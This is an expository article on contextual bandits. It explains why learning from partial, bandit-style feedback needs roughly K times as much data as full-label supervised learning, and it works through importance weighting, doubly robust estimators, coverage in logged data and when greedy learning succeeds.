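# Contextual bandits and full-information supervised learning: how much more data partial feedback requires

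## Full labels versus the reward of one chosen action

In a contextual bandit problem, a program repeatedly receives some information, picks one of several actions and finds out how well that action did, but not how well the others would have done. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler who pulls one arm does not learn what the other arms would have paid. In *Introduction to Contextual Bandits*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) use the example of a website that picks a news story for each visitor, where the information is the visitor's location and reading habits, the actions are perhaps thirty stories, and the reward is a click.

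In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer, which also shows how every other answer would have done. A bandit learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, so it may need more examples to learn equally well. Researchers have worked for over two decades on how many more it needs, a question that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. The problem is still much easier than full reinforcement learning, where actions change the situations that come later. A contextual bandit learner has to try different actions, but it never has to work out which of many past actions earned a late reward, as Dudik, Hsu and colleagues (2011) observe in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits*.

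### The two protocols

For example, a city office might need to send each incoming letter to one of ten departments, numbered 1 to 10. The text of the letter is the context, x, and the departments are the K = 10 possible actions. The reward is 1 for choosing the correct department and 0 otherwise. Letters are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, so past letters are representative of future ones.

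A round with full information goes as follows:

1. A letter arrives.
2. The learner names a department, say 3.
3. A clerk announces the correct department, which is 7.

A round with bandit feedback begins identically and ends differently:

1. The same letter arrives.
2. The learner sends it to department 3.
3. Department 3 sends it back marked "wrong".

After this single round the two learners hold different records. The table adds the case in which the bandit learner happens to guess correctly.

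| Feedback | Answer received | Rewards now known | Departments still possible for this letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | "7" | all ten | 1 |
| Bandit, after choosing 3 | "wrong" | one | 9 |
| Bandit, after choosing 7 | "right" | all ten, since only one department is correct | 1 |

The full-information learner can now mark every sorting rule it is considering as right or wrong on this letter. If the bandit learner finds out that department 3 was wrong, it can mark the rules that would have chosen department 3 as wrong, but it cannot tell which of the remaining rules, if any, were right. A correct guess gives it the same information as the full label, but a learner that guesses at random among ten departments is correct only one time in ten.

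Classification of this kind is a special case of the general problem Dudik and colleagues describe, in which each round has a context and a list of K rewards, and the learner sees only the reward for the action it took. Several actions may have high rewards in the same round. A visitor might click on any of four out of ten stories if shown it, or on none of them, so a click on the one story shown leaves the other nine rewards unknown.

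Right-or-wrong feedback on labels has practical uses. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, give the example of ImageNet, an image collection with more than 10,000 possible labels. A human rater sees an image and the program's proposed label, and says whether the label fits. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning*, note that judging a proposed label can be easier than finding the right one in a long list.

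With full information, the learner's guess in step 2 has no effect on what it sees, so the office could skip the guessing and hand over a pile of labelled letters. With bandit feedback, the guess determines which reward the learner observes. A learner that always chooses department 3 gets almost no evidence for preferring it to any other department, however many letters it processes. Bandit learners therefore explore, meaning that they choose some actions partly to learn their rewards. They usually choose at random and correct for having chosen some actions more often than others by importance weighting, which divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing the action that produced it.

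### What the learner has to deliver

A policy, usually called a "hypothesis" in classification, is a rule that assigns an action to every context. The learner starts with a fixed class of N policies, for example a million candidate sorting rules, and tries to do about as well as the best of them. The value of a policy π is its expected reward on a new context, V(π) = E[r(π(x))]. For the city office, this is the fraction of letters that the rule sends to the correct department.

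Two numbers describe how good the result must be. The accuracy ε is the permitted shortfall in value, and δ is the permitted probability of failure, so that 1−δ is the confidence. The policy π̂ that the learner returns must satisfy

V(π̂) ≥ max V(π) − ε, with probability at least 1−δ,

where the maximum runs over the N policies in the class. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the returned rule is within five percentage points of the best one in at least 99 of 100 repetitions of the training, on average. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, explains why both allowances are necessary. A random sample always has some chance of being unrepresentative, which calls for δ. Even a representative sample is finite and misses fine details, which calls for ε. Guarantees of this form go by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and date from work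 by Leslie Valiant in 1984.

The sample complexity is the smallest number of rounds T that secures the guarantee for any unknown source of contexts and rewards. *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits* (Erez, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it for contextual bandits in the same way as the textbook does for labelled examples, so dividing the first by the second gives how many times as much data bandit feedback requires.

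The amount of data required also depends heavily on whether the problem is assumed to be realizable, meaning that some policy in the class is never wrong. The agnostic setting, which David Haussler formalized in 1992, drops this assumption. It is often more realistic, since two letters with the same wording may belong in different departments because of facts that the text leaves out. In this setting, the learner's error is compared with that of the best policy in the class. If that policy misroutes 12% of letters, an accuracy of 0.05 allows the learner to return one that misroutes 17%.

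### How many examples full labels require

The realizable case is the easier one. Take a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all letters. The probability that it gets m random letters right without a single error is at most (1−ε)^m, which is no larger than e^(−εm). The class contains at most N such bad rules, so the probability that any of them has a clean record is at most N·e^(−εm). This falls to δ once

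m ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε.

With that many labelled letters, the learner can return any rule that made no errors on them.

In the agnostic case a clean record may not exist, and the learner returns the rule with the fewest errors. For this to be safe, the observed error rates of all N rules have to be close to their true error rates at the same time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, bounds the probability that the observed rate of one rule is off by more than ε/2. The bound is 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding it up over N rules gives the requirement in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David:

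m ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ)/ε².

The same argument covers rewards other than right and wrong. Agarwal and Kakade prove that after m rounds in which the learner sees every reward, the policy with the highest total so far is within √(2·ln(2N/δ)/m) of the best. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for m gives the same number, 2·ln(2N/δ)/ε².

For the office with a million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give sample sizes of 369 letters in the realizable case and 15,292 in the agnostic case. Halving ε raises these to 737 and 61,165. With ε back at 0.05, going from a million rules to a million million raises them only to 645 and 26,344, because N enters through its logarithm. The realizable case needs far fewer letters because the sample has to establish less. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the realizable bound only excludes the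 event that a bad hypothesis makes no mistakes on the sample, without estimating the error of every hypothesis.

These baselines are upper bounds, so dividing by them can understate how much more data partial feedback requires. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) cites lower bounds of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² for problems with two labels. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. If a class consists of all 2^d labellings of d items, then d = log₂ N and the baselines are right up to a constant. Other classes need less data than their size suggests.

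K appears in neither formula, so with full labels and a fixed number of rules, a thousand departments require no more letters than ten departments do. For infinite classes, ln N is infinite and a dimension has to replace it. The agnostic upper bound of Daniely and colleagues for such classes includes a factor of ln K, which is still far less than K.

### The factor of K

The best-known comparison of how much data the two settings require comes from Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2011). They wrote in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* that competing with any set of strategies in the contextual bandit setting takes "only a factor of K more experience than for supervised learning", at the same accuracy and confidence. In the agnostic case, the office would need roughly 150,000 letters with a right-or-wrong verdict instead of 15,292 labelled letters. The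 150,000 figure is a rough guide because the claim concerns the order of growth and ignores constants.

The claim is that K times as much data is enough for any policies and any rewards, though a particular problem may need less. Erez and Chen's 2026 paper gives K·ln(N/δ)/ε² as the rate that follows from the standard algorithms, and improves it for problems with few rewarded actions per context.

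The comparison holds the class of policies, the accuracy and the confidence fixed. The two learners can also differ in what they need besides data, and some of these differences are large.

Exp4.P, the algorithm behind the claim, requires too much computation for many useful policy classes because it stores a separate weight for each of the N policies. A million weights are manageable, but many useful classes are far too large to list. Dudik and colleagues point out that supervised methods such as logistic regression can search such classes without listing them. Their bandit algorithm narrows the computational gap with supervised learning by calling a supervised learner as a subroutine. Zhang and colleagues put no limit on computation and count only examples.

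The comparison also depends on what each answer costs, because the factor of K counts only rounds. A round with a verdict may be much cheaper than a round with a full label. If a verdict costs less than a tenth of what a clerk's answer costs, the office saves money by buying ten times as many verdicts. The news website cannot get full labels at all, because nobody can observe what a visitor would have done with stories that were not shown.

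A bandit learner also loses reward while it learns. An office that sends 1,000 real letters to departments at random to collect training data misroutes about 900 of them, whereas training on letters that are already labelled misroutes none. Sample complexity guarantees don't count this loss, because they cover only the policy the learner returns at the end.

### Examples, regret and mistakes

Researchers who care about losses during learning measure regret, which is the total reward of the best policy in the class over T rounds minus the learner's total reward. If the best sorting rule would have handled 8,800 of 10,000 letters correctly and the learner handled 8,000, its regret is 800. A learner with low regret can also provide a good final policy, because the policies it used did well on average, so one picked from them at random does well in expectation. But low regret isn't necessary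 for a good final policy, since a learner that guesses at random throughout training has high regret and can still return an excellent rule.

Partial feedback increases regret by a smaller factor than it increases the number of examples needed. Beygelzimer and colleagues give a regret of order √(T·ln N) for full labels and √(KT·ln N) for their bandit algorithm, a ratio of √K, or about 3.2 for ten departments. This is consistent with a factor of K in examples because both regrets grow like √T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and a learner with √K times the regret needs K times as many rounds to reach the same average.

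A third line of work counts mistakes. It belongs to the online setting, where items may arrive in any order, even the worst possible one, and there is no random source to sample from. In the realizable case, the learner can aim for a fixed limit on its total number of wrong guesses that does not depend on ε or T. The number of mistakes can be much smaller than the number of examples. Suppose the learner knows how to route everything except one printed form, which makes up one letter in a thousand. If it tries the departments one after another, it makes at most nine mistakes on that form, but it may have to wait for thousands of letters before it has made them.

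For this setting, *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) bounds the ratio of bandit to full-information mistakes by 8·K·log K in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, it bounds the ratio of regrets by √K up to logarithmic factors. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) lowers the realizable bound to 6K for learners that may randomize their guesses.

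## Random choices and the K-fold cost of estimating every policy

The simplest bandit learner picks each of the K actions with probability 1/K for n rounds, whatever the context. It then uses the log of those rounds to estimate the value of every policy in the class, and returns the policy with the highest estimate. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Lecture 4*, calls this approach "explore-first". It gives up a lot of reward while exploring, but its data requirement, including the factor of K, is easy to derive.

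### Counting the rounds that match

Suppose the city office sends 1,000 letters to departments at random, and wants to know how well one particular sorting rule would have done on them. The rule would have sent the first letter to department 4. If the letter did go to department 4, the log contains the verdict on the rule's choice. If it went to one of the other nine, the log usually has nothing to say about the rule. (A verdict of "right" for another department would also settle the matter, but the general argument makes no use of that.)

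The random choice matches the rule's choice on about one letter in ten, so about 100 of the 1,000 rounds can be used to evaluate the rule. Those 100 are a fair sample because the chance of a match is the same for every letter. In general, n rounds of uniform random choice give about n/K useful rounds for any one policy. Agarwal and Kakade make the same observation about their version of this learner. If a full-information learner needs m examples to judge its policies, the bandit learner needs about K·m.

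This count gives the right answer but isn't a proof, because different policies match the log on different rounds and the number of matches varies by chance. Importance weighting deals with both problems by scoring every policy on all n rounds.

### The importance-weighted estimate

In each round the learner sees a context x, picks action a with probability p(a|x), and observes the reward r. Its estimate of what policy π would have earned in that round is

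r̂(π) = r · 1{π(x) = a} / p(a|x),

where 1{π(x) = a} equals 1 if the policy agrees with the action and 0 if it does not. Under uniform choice, p(a|x) = 1/K, so a matching round counts as K·r and any other round counts as zero. The estimated value V̂(π) is the average of r̂(π) over the n rounds.

*Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) traces this estimator back at least to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Langford and Zhang) describes it as filling in the missing rewards, so that the log becomes an ordinary supervised dataset. A letter that went correctly to department 7 enters the dataset with a reward of 10 for department 7 and 0 for the other nine. A letter that went to a wrong department enters with 0 for all ten. None of these entries matches the true rewards, which are 1 for the correct department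 and 0 for the rest, but they are right on average over the random choices.

To see why, fix a context x and its K rewards r(1), …, r(K), so that only the learner's random action varies. Then

E[r̂(π)] = Σₐ p(a|x) · r(a) · 1{π(x) = a} / p(a|x) = r(π(x)).

The probability of choosing each action cancels with the same probability in the denominator, and the indicator removes every term of the sum except the one for the policy's own action. Averaging over contexts and rewards then gives E[r̂(π)] = V(π), so the estimate is unbiased. This requires p(π(x)|x) > 0, which uniform choice guarantees for every policy.

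### Second moment and range

An unbiased estimate may still vary so much that it takes a great many rounds to settle down. The same calculation with the square of the estimate shows how much it varies:

E[r̂(π)²] = Σₐ p(a|x) · r(a)² · 1{π(x) = a} / p(a|x)² = r(π(x))² / p(π(x)|x).

Squaring the estimate means dividing by the chosen action's probability twice, and averaging over the random choice cancels only one of these divisions. If the K actions are chosen uniformly, the second moment is K·r(π(x))². A full-information learner observes r(π(x)) directly, so its second moment is r(π(x))², and bandit feedback multiplies this by exactly K. Bandit feedback also widens the range, turning rewards between 0 and 1 into estimates between 0 and K.

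Agarwal and Kakade (2019) show in *Exploration in Contextual Bandits* that, for other ways of choosing actions, the second moment is at most the average of 1/p(π(x)|x). Uniform choice makes this average K for every policy. When each context has only one correct label, most rewards are zero. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* that carefully chosen probabilities can then keep the second moment below a constant for every policy.

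Part of the extra variation comes from the random choices themselves, not from uncertainty about rewards. A sorting rule that is correct on every letter has an observed success rate of exactly 1 after 1,000 labelled letters. After 1,000 verdicts on random choices, its estimated value is the number of rounds in which the random choice matched the rule's, times 10, divided by 1,000. The number of matches averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the estimate is typically off by almost 0.1, even though the verdict in every matching round was "right".

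### From one policy to the best of N

As with full labels, all N estimates have to be accurate at the same time. If every V̂(π) is within ε/2 of V(π), the policy with the highest estimate has a value within ε of the best policy's.

Bernstein's inequality bounds the chance that an average strays from its mean, using both the variance and the range of the quantities in the average. For n independent quantities with variance at most σ², none of which can differ from its mean by more than M, the probability that their average is off by t or more is at most

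2·exp(−n·t² / (2σ² + 2M·t/3)).

The derivation then takes three steps.

1. The variance never exceeds the second moment, so σ² = K and M = K are valid choices for the weighted estimate. With full labels, σ² = 1 and M = 1 are valid.
2. The probability that at least one of N estimates is off by t is at most N times the bound for a single estimate. This is the union bound.
3. Setting t = ε/2, requiring the total to be at most δ and solving for n gives

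n ≥ K · (8 + 4ε/3) · ln(2N/δ) / ε².

This is of order K·ln(N/δ)/ε². The calculation for full labels is the same with 1 in place of K, so the ratio of the two bounds is exactly K. Langford and Zhang also apply Bernstein's inequality with a range and a second moment of K when they analyze their algorithm, and they find an error that shrinks like √(K·ln N/n).

For the office with K = 10 departments, N = 1,000,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numbers are as follows:

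- ln(2N/δ) = ln(200,000,000) ≈ 19.114
- 8 + 4ε/3 ≈ 8.067
- full labels: 8.067 × 19.114 / 0.0025 ≈ 61,700 letters
- right-or-wrong verdicts: 10 times as many, or about 617,000 letters

The result agrees with the counting argument, since each rule matches the random choice on about 61,700 of the 617,000 letters. At this accuracy, the range contributes the term 4ε/3, which is less than 1% of the total.

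### One log for a million policies

The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies because all of them share the same data. When a letter goes to department 3, the verdict is evidence about every rule that would have sent it there. With a million rules and ten departments, each verdict is evidence about 100,000 rules on average. The learner can also use the log to evaluate rules that nobody had thought of when it was collected, provided that the choice of rules doesn't depend on the log.

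A larger policy class requires each estimate to be more reliable. To keep the total probability of failure at δ, the learner has to keep each of the N policies' probability of failure to δ/N. Bernstein's bound falls exponentially with n, so the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with N. With this inequality, estimating the value of a single sorting rule takes about 171,000 rounds, and estimating the values of a million takes about 617,000, or 3.6 times as many.

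The learner could instead give each policy its own trial, as companies do in A/B tests. During its trial, the policy chooses every action and the learner records the unweighted rewards. By the Hoeffding bound for full labels, each trial would take 15,292 letters, so a million trials would take about 15 billion. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), which describes a system for learning from randomized decisions, compares the two methods at a fixed amount of data. The error bound grows with the square root of ln N for a shared random log, but roughly with the square root of N for separate trials. Langford and Zhang similarly point out that treating each policy as a separate slot machine ignores the fact that many policies choose the same action.

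Testing each policy in a separate trial needs less data than choosing actions uniformly at random when there are fewer policies than actions. With three sorting rules and ten departments, separate trials need about three times as much data as full labels, whereas uniform choice needs ten times as much. Learning usually involves large policy classes, for which uniform choice needs far less data than separate trials.

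### Comparing bounds from the same inequality

The 61,700 labelled letters in this example are about four times the 15,292 that Hoeffding's inequality gave for the same office. Both numbers are valid upper bounds, but they come from different inequalities, and mixing them changes how much more data bandit feedback appears to require.

| Inequality for full labels | Inequality for bandit feedback | Labelled letters | Bandit rounds | Ratio |
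|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Bernstein | 61,674 | 616,740 | 10 |
| Hoeffding | Bernstein | 15,292 | 616,740 | 40 |
| Hoeffding | Hoeffding | 15,292 | 1,529,107 | 100 |

The ratio of 40 comes from treating the two learners differently. Hoeffding's inequality uses the fact that a reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The Bernstein calculation used the second moment instead, which can be as large as 1. This gives the full-information learner a fourfold advantage unrelated to feedback.

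Using one inequality on both sides is necessary but not sufficient, as the last row shows. The sample size that Hoeffding's inequality requires depends on the square of the range and not on the variance, so stretching the range from 1 to K multiplies it by K². Agarwal and Kakade's introductory analysis of uniform exploration has this form, with an error of K·√(2·ln(2N/δ)/n). The bound is valid but loose. A quantity between 0 and 10 can have a variance of up to 25 if it takes the two extreme values equally often, but with K = 10 the weighted estimate is zero in at least nine rounds out of ten and has a second moment of at most 10. In their later lecture, Agarwal and Kakade call the range-based bound "remarkably crude" and replace it with Bernstein's.

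### What a reward model can save

The weighted estimate treats every round without a match as a zero, even if the learner knows roughly what the policy's action would have earned. To use this knowledge, the learner can build a reward model r̃(x, a) that predicts the reward of each action in each context, for example by regression on earlier data.

The learner could score each policy using only the model's predicted rewards. This requires no weights and usually has low variance, but any systematic error in the model carries over into the estimate. If the model is a linear regression and the true rewards are far from linear, more data may never remove the error.

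The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses importance weighting only to correct it:

r̂_DR(π) = r̃(x, π(x)) + (r − r̃(x, a)) · 1{π(x) = a} / p(a|x).

The second term has average r(π(x)) − r̃(x, π(x)), by the same cancellation as before. Adding the prediction back leaves r(π(x)), so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, provided the model doesn't depend on the rounds it helps to score. A common way to ensure this is to split the log into halves, fit a model on each half and use it to score policies on the other. The name "doubly robust" refers to the more general property that the estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the action probabilities are correct. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) analyzes this property for cases where the learner has to estimate the probabilities as well.

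Their variance formula shows what the model can and cannot save. Write r*(x, a) for the true expected reward of action a in context x. Under uniform choice, with correct probabilities, the variance of the doubly robust estimate in a single round is

Var[r*(x, π(x))] + K · E[noise] + (K − 1) · E[(r̃ − r*)²].

The first term reflects differences between contexts. The noise is the variance of the reward around r* for the policy's action. The last term is the model's squared error for that action, and it is the only term that a better model shrinks. With full labels, the variance is the first term plus the noise, without the factor of K.

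For example, suppose a sorting rule is right with probability 0.88 on every letter, and the remaining 12% depends on facts the text leaves out. The noise is then 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.106.

| Estimate of the rule's value | Variance in one round | Multiple of the full-label variance |
|---|---|---|
| Full labels | 0.106 | 1 |
| Importance weighting, no model | 8.03 | 76 |
| Doubly robust, always predicting 0.5 | 2.36 | 22 |
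| Doubly robust, perfect model | 1.06 | 10 |

The plain weighted estimate has much more than ten times the variance it would have under full labels here, because for a rule that is usually right, most of the variance comes from the random number of matches. A perfect model removes that part, leaving ten times the variance under full labels.

Even a constant prediction of 0.5, which contains no information about letters or departments, improves the general guarantee. It limits the variance to K/4 for every policy, which lowers the bound for the office from 617,000 rounds to about 156,000. Full labels benefit from the same refinement. With a variance of at most 1/4, Bernstein's inequality requires 15,801 labelled letters, so the ratio is still about 10. Dudík and Erhan note that an earlier algorithm, the Offset Tree, can be seen as using a crude reward estimate in a similar way.

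Better models helped in that paper's experiments. The researchers simulated bandit feedback on nine public classification datasets with between 4 and 26 labels by picking one label at random for each example and revealing only whether it was correct. Over 500 repetitions, the doubly robust estimates of a classifier's error were closer to the truth than the plain weighted estimates, even though the reward model was simple and linear. Classifiers trained on the doubly robust estimates also made fewer test errors than those trained on the weighted estimates.

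A reward model does not improve the worst case, for two reasons. First, if a policy's rewards are coin flips, even a perfect model leaves a variance of K/4 because of noise, compared with 1/4 under full labels. Second, the learner may have no way to obtain a good model. In *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016) study how accurately any method can estimate the value of one fixed policy from a log when only limits on the rewards' size and noise are known. They prove that if contexts vary continuously, so that none ever repeats, the worst-case mean squared error for large enough logs is at least a constant times the average squared weight divided by n. Under uniform choice the average squared weight is K, so the error is of order K/n even if the rewards have no noise. This is because the log shows the reward of only one action in each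 context, which without further assumptions gives no information about the rewards in other contexts.

Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator both match this limit up to a constant. When the same contexts return often enough for the learner to average the rewards of each action in each context, the part of the limit that depends on the size of the rewards disappears. The part that depends on the noise remains, still multiplied by K. The result of Wang and colleagues applies to estimating a given policy from a given log, so a separate lower bound is needed to rule out a better way of exploring to find the best policy.

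## What exploration supplies and what happens without it

Choosing actions uniformly at random increases the data required by a factor of K. A greedy learner, which always takes the action that has done best so far, can sometimes avoid this increase. In other cases it settles on the wrong action, and no amount of further data corrects it.

### A greedy learner with two stories

Suppose a news website has two stories. Visitors click on story A 30% of the time and on story B 50% of the time, but the learner knows neither rate and has no information about the visitors. A visitor's response to one story doesn't reveal how they would have responded to the other, whereas in the city office example with two departments and one correct answer, a verdict of "wrong" for one department reveals that the other is right. The learner shows each story once, then always shows the one with the higher average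 click rate so far.

With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the first visitor clicks on A and the second ignores B. B's average is then 0, while A's can fall but never reach 0, because it includes that first click. The learner therefore shows A to everyone else and loses 0.2 clicks per visitor, or about 2,000 clicks over 10,000 visitors. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives this kind of bad start as the classic failure of greedy learning. Since it happens at least 15% of the time, the learner can never guarantee with more than 85% confidence that its choice will fall short of the best option by less than 0.2 clicks per visitor, however long it runs.

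To see why more visitors don't help, compare the true situation with a second world in which B is the worse story.

| | Click rate of A | Click rate of B | Better story | Data after the learner settles on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 30% | 50% | B | visitors see A, 30% click |
| World 2 | 30% | 10% | A | visitors see A, 30% click |

From the third visitor on, both worlds produce identical data. The only evidence about B is that one visitor ignored it, which is 1.8 times as likely in World 2 as in World 1 (0.9 against 0.5). After a million visitors the ratio is still 1.8. The learner therefore cannot tell whether it is in World 2, where staying with A is correct, or in World 1, where it is a mistake.

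A fixed amount of exploration solves the problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, showing each story to 300 visitors (600 in total) brings both observed rates within 0.1 of the true rates with 99% probability, which is enough to identify the better story in either world.

### What a log has to contain

The same difficulty arises when a learner receives a log of an earlier system's choices. If that system showed A to every visitor, the log looks the same in both worlds, so any method of analysing it gives the same answer in both. In at least one world, that answer is wrong at least half the time.

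Companies often fit an ordinary regression to such logs to predict clicks, and show each visitor the story with the highest prediction. Agarwal and Kakade warn that this regression is only reliable for the kinds of choices the old system made. Even an excellent test error on the log may have little to do with how many clicks the regression will get once it chooses the stories. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, describe a milder case in which the log contains one action a million times and another a hundred times. A regression that has to trade off accuracy between the two will fit the common action well and the rare one badly. The new system may then choose the rare action because of a bad prediction.

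The general condition for learning from a log is that every action a competing policy might take had a positive probability of being chosen:

p(π(x)|x) > 0 for every context x and every policy π in the class,

where p now refers to the system that produced the log. Agarwal and Kakade call this condition coverage. It places no demands on actions that no policy in the class would take.

Small gaps in coverage do limited damage. If a policy takes unlogged actions in 3% of contexts and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the log determines the policy's value only to within a range 0.03 wide. Larger gaps can make a bad policy look as good as a much better one. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives an example in which rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one has a value of −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unlogged actions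 60% of the time, and each of these would earn −1. Even with infinite data, importance weighting counts them as 0, so it estimates the bad policy's value as −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

With rewards between 0 and 1, counting unlogged actions as 0 is the most pessimistic assumption possible. It prevents a policy from looking good because of its unlogged actions, but the learner may overlook an excellent policy that relies on them. Accordingly, the guarantee of Strehl and colleagues compares the learner only with policies whose actions all had a logged probability above some threshold.

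Sachdeva and colleagues consider three ways of handling gaps in the log: forbidding unlogged actions, predicting their rewards with a model, and excluding policies that use them too often. They found the last particularly effective in experiments. Each method either gives up on some policies or relies on assumptions about unobserved rewards. The alternative is to collect the missing data. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses the log for the actions it covers and explores only the others.

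### What a rare action costs

With coverage, some amount of data is enough, but that amount grows with the average of 1/p(π(x)|x), just as it does when the learner makes the random choices itself. If the old system took an action 1% of the time, this average is 100 for a policy that always takes that action. The average is also 100 under uniform choice among K = 100 actions.

The number of available actions makes no difference here. For this policy, a log with only two actions, split 99 to 1, requires as many rounds as a log of uniform choices among a hundred. With the Bernstein bound used for the city office, the requirement rises from 61,674 fully labelled rounds to about 6.2 million logged ones, of which about 62,000 contain the rare action. A policy that takes the rare action less often needs less data. If it takes the rare action in a tenth of contexts and the common one otherwise, the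 average inverse probability is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1/0.99, or about 11.

Inverse probabilities also explain why the data requirement depends on K, the number of actions. In any context, the probabilities of the K actions add up to 1, so at least one action has a probability of 1/K or less. A policy that always takes the least likely action therefore has an average inverse probability of at least K, however the learner explores. Compared with uniform choice, a learner that concentrates on a few actions needs less data to evaluate the policies that use them and more to evaluate the others. A greedy learner is the extreme case, since the actions it abandons have probability zero and evaluating policies that use them would require infinite data.

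A better estimator doesn't in general remove the need for extra data, because Wang and colleagues' lower bound for contexts that never repeat grows with the same average.

### Logs without recorded probabilities

So far the learner has had access to the logging probabilities. A system that randomizes on purpose can record them, but many systems choose by fixed rules and record only the choice.

Changes to the rule for choosing actions can sometimes replace randomization. Suppose a website shows advertisement A to everyone on Monday and B to everyone on Tuesday, with equal numbers of visitors. Strehl and colleagues prove that the learner can treat each visitor as having had a 0.5 probability of seeing each advertisement. The proof requires that Monday's and Tuesday's visitors come from the same distribution and that the rules not depend on the data used for evaluation. If the website never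 changes its rule, the other advertisement has probability zero, and its performance can't be estimated from the data.

Their method first estimates the logging probabilities by regression. It then divides each reward by the estimated probability or by a threshold τ, whichever is larger, so that no single round gets an enormous weight. Compared with the best policy whose actions all had a probability above τ, the returned policy loses at most

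(2/τ) · (√E[q(x)] + √(ln(2N/δ)/(2T))),

where q(x) is the largest squared error among the estimated probabilities in context x. The second term shrinks as the log grows. The first shrinks only if the probability estimates improve, and dividing by τ magnifies it. With τ = 0.01, a typical error of 0.001 in the probabilities contributes 2 × 0.001/0.01 = 0.2 to the bound, which is far too much for most purposes. Recording the true probabilities removes this term entirely.

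### Contexts that do the exploring

Deliberate exploration is sometimes unacceptable. A doctor may consider it unethical to give a patient a treatment that looks inferior in order to learn about it. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that a greedy learner can succeed if patients differ enough, because it then chooses different treatments for different patients.

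In their model, a context is a list of d numbers x, and action i earns x·β_i plus noise, where the vector β_i is unknown. The learner estimates each β_i by least squares from the rounds in which it took action i, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The main theorem covers two actions and makes three assumptions:

1. The contexts and the vectors β_i have bounded length.
2. Near-ties are rare. For some constant C₀ and every κ > 0, the probability that 0 < |x·(β₁ − β₂)| ≤ κ is at most C₀·κ.
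3. The contexts are diverse. For some λ₀ > 0 and every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ · 1{x·u ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀.

The diversity assumption means that if a plane through the origin cuts the space of contexts in two, the contexts on either side still vary in every direction. A greedy learner makes such a cut by taking action 1 when x·(β̂₁ − β̂₂) is positive and action 2 when it is negative. Bastani and colleagues show that each action therefore has a probability of at least λ₀/x_max² of being chosen in each round, whatever the current estimates are, where x_max is the greatest length of a context. For a context of ten independent coin flips coded as +1 or −1, λ₀ = 1/2 and x_max² = 10, so each action has at least a 5% chance of being chosen in each round.

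Under these assumptions, the greedy learner's regret grows like log T, the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting. The learner still lacks coverage in the earlier sense, because its choice for any particular patient is usually not random. The linear model makes up for this by letting the learner use rewards from one group of patients to predict rewards for another. Variety among patients would not be enough without a correct model.

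The example with two stories violates only the diversity assumption. The learner has no information about visitors, so x is 1 for everyone, with β = 0.3 for story A and 0.5 for story B. These values are bounded, and near-ties are rare in the required sense with C₀ = 5. But for u = −1, x·u is negative for every visitor, so the expectation in the diversity assumption is zero. Once the estimates favour A, no visitor ever arrives for whom B looks better. Any model with an intercept (a constant term for each action) violates the assumption in the same way. Such models are common because one treatment is often better than another on average.

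Without diversity, or with more than two actions, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability. Less noise, larger differences between actions and more initial samples all raise this probability. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy and checks whether the contexts observed for each action vary enough. If they don't, it switches to a standard algorithm that explores. Greedy-First's regret grows like log T even without the diversity assumption.

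### When greedy learning succeeds

Slivkins and colleagues give an exact condition for any problem with finitely many contexts, actions and possible reward functions. The learner knows the list of possible reward functions and that the true one is on it. In each round, it picks the function that best fits the data so far and takes the action with the highest reward under that function.

The condition concerns decoys, which are alternative worlds like World 2. A decoy is a reward function on the list whose best policy is not truly the best, but which correctly predicts that policy's true rewards in every context. A learner that follows the decoy's best policy therefore sees exactly what the decoy predicts. If there is no decoy, greedy regret grows at most like log t, whatever data the learner starts with, though the constant in front of log t may be very large. If there is a decoy and the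 learner starts with one sample of each action in each context, it has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of following the decoy's policy forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

Extra knowledge can rule out a decoy. Suppose the learner knows that the two stories' click rates add up to 80%. Once it learns that A's rate is 30%, it can conclude that B's is 50% and rule out World 2 without ever showing B.

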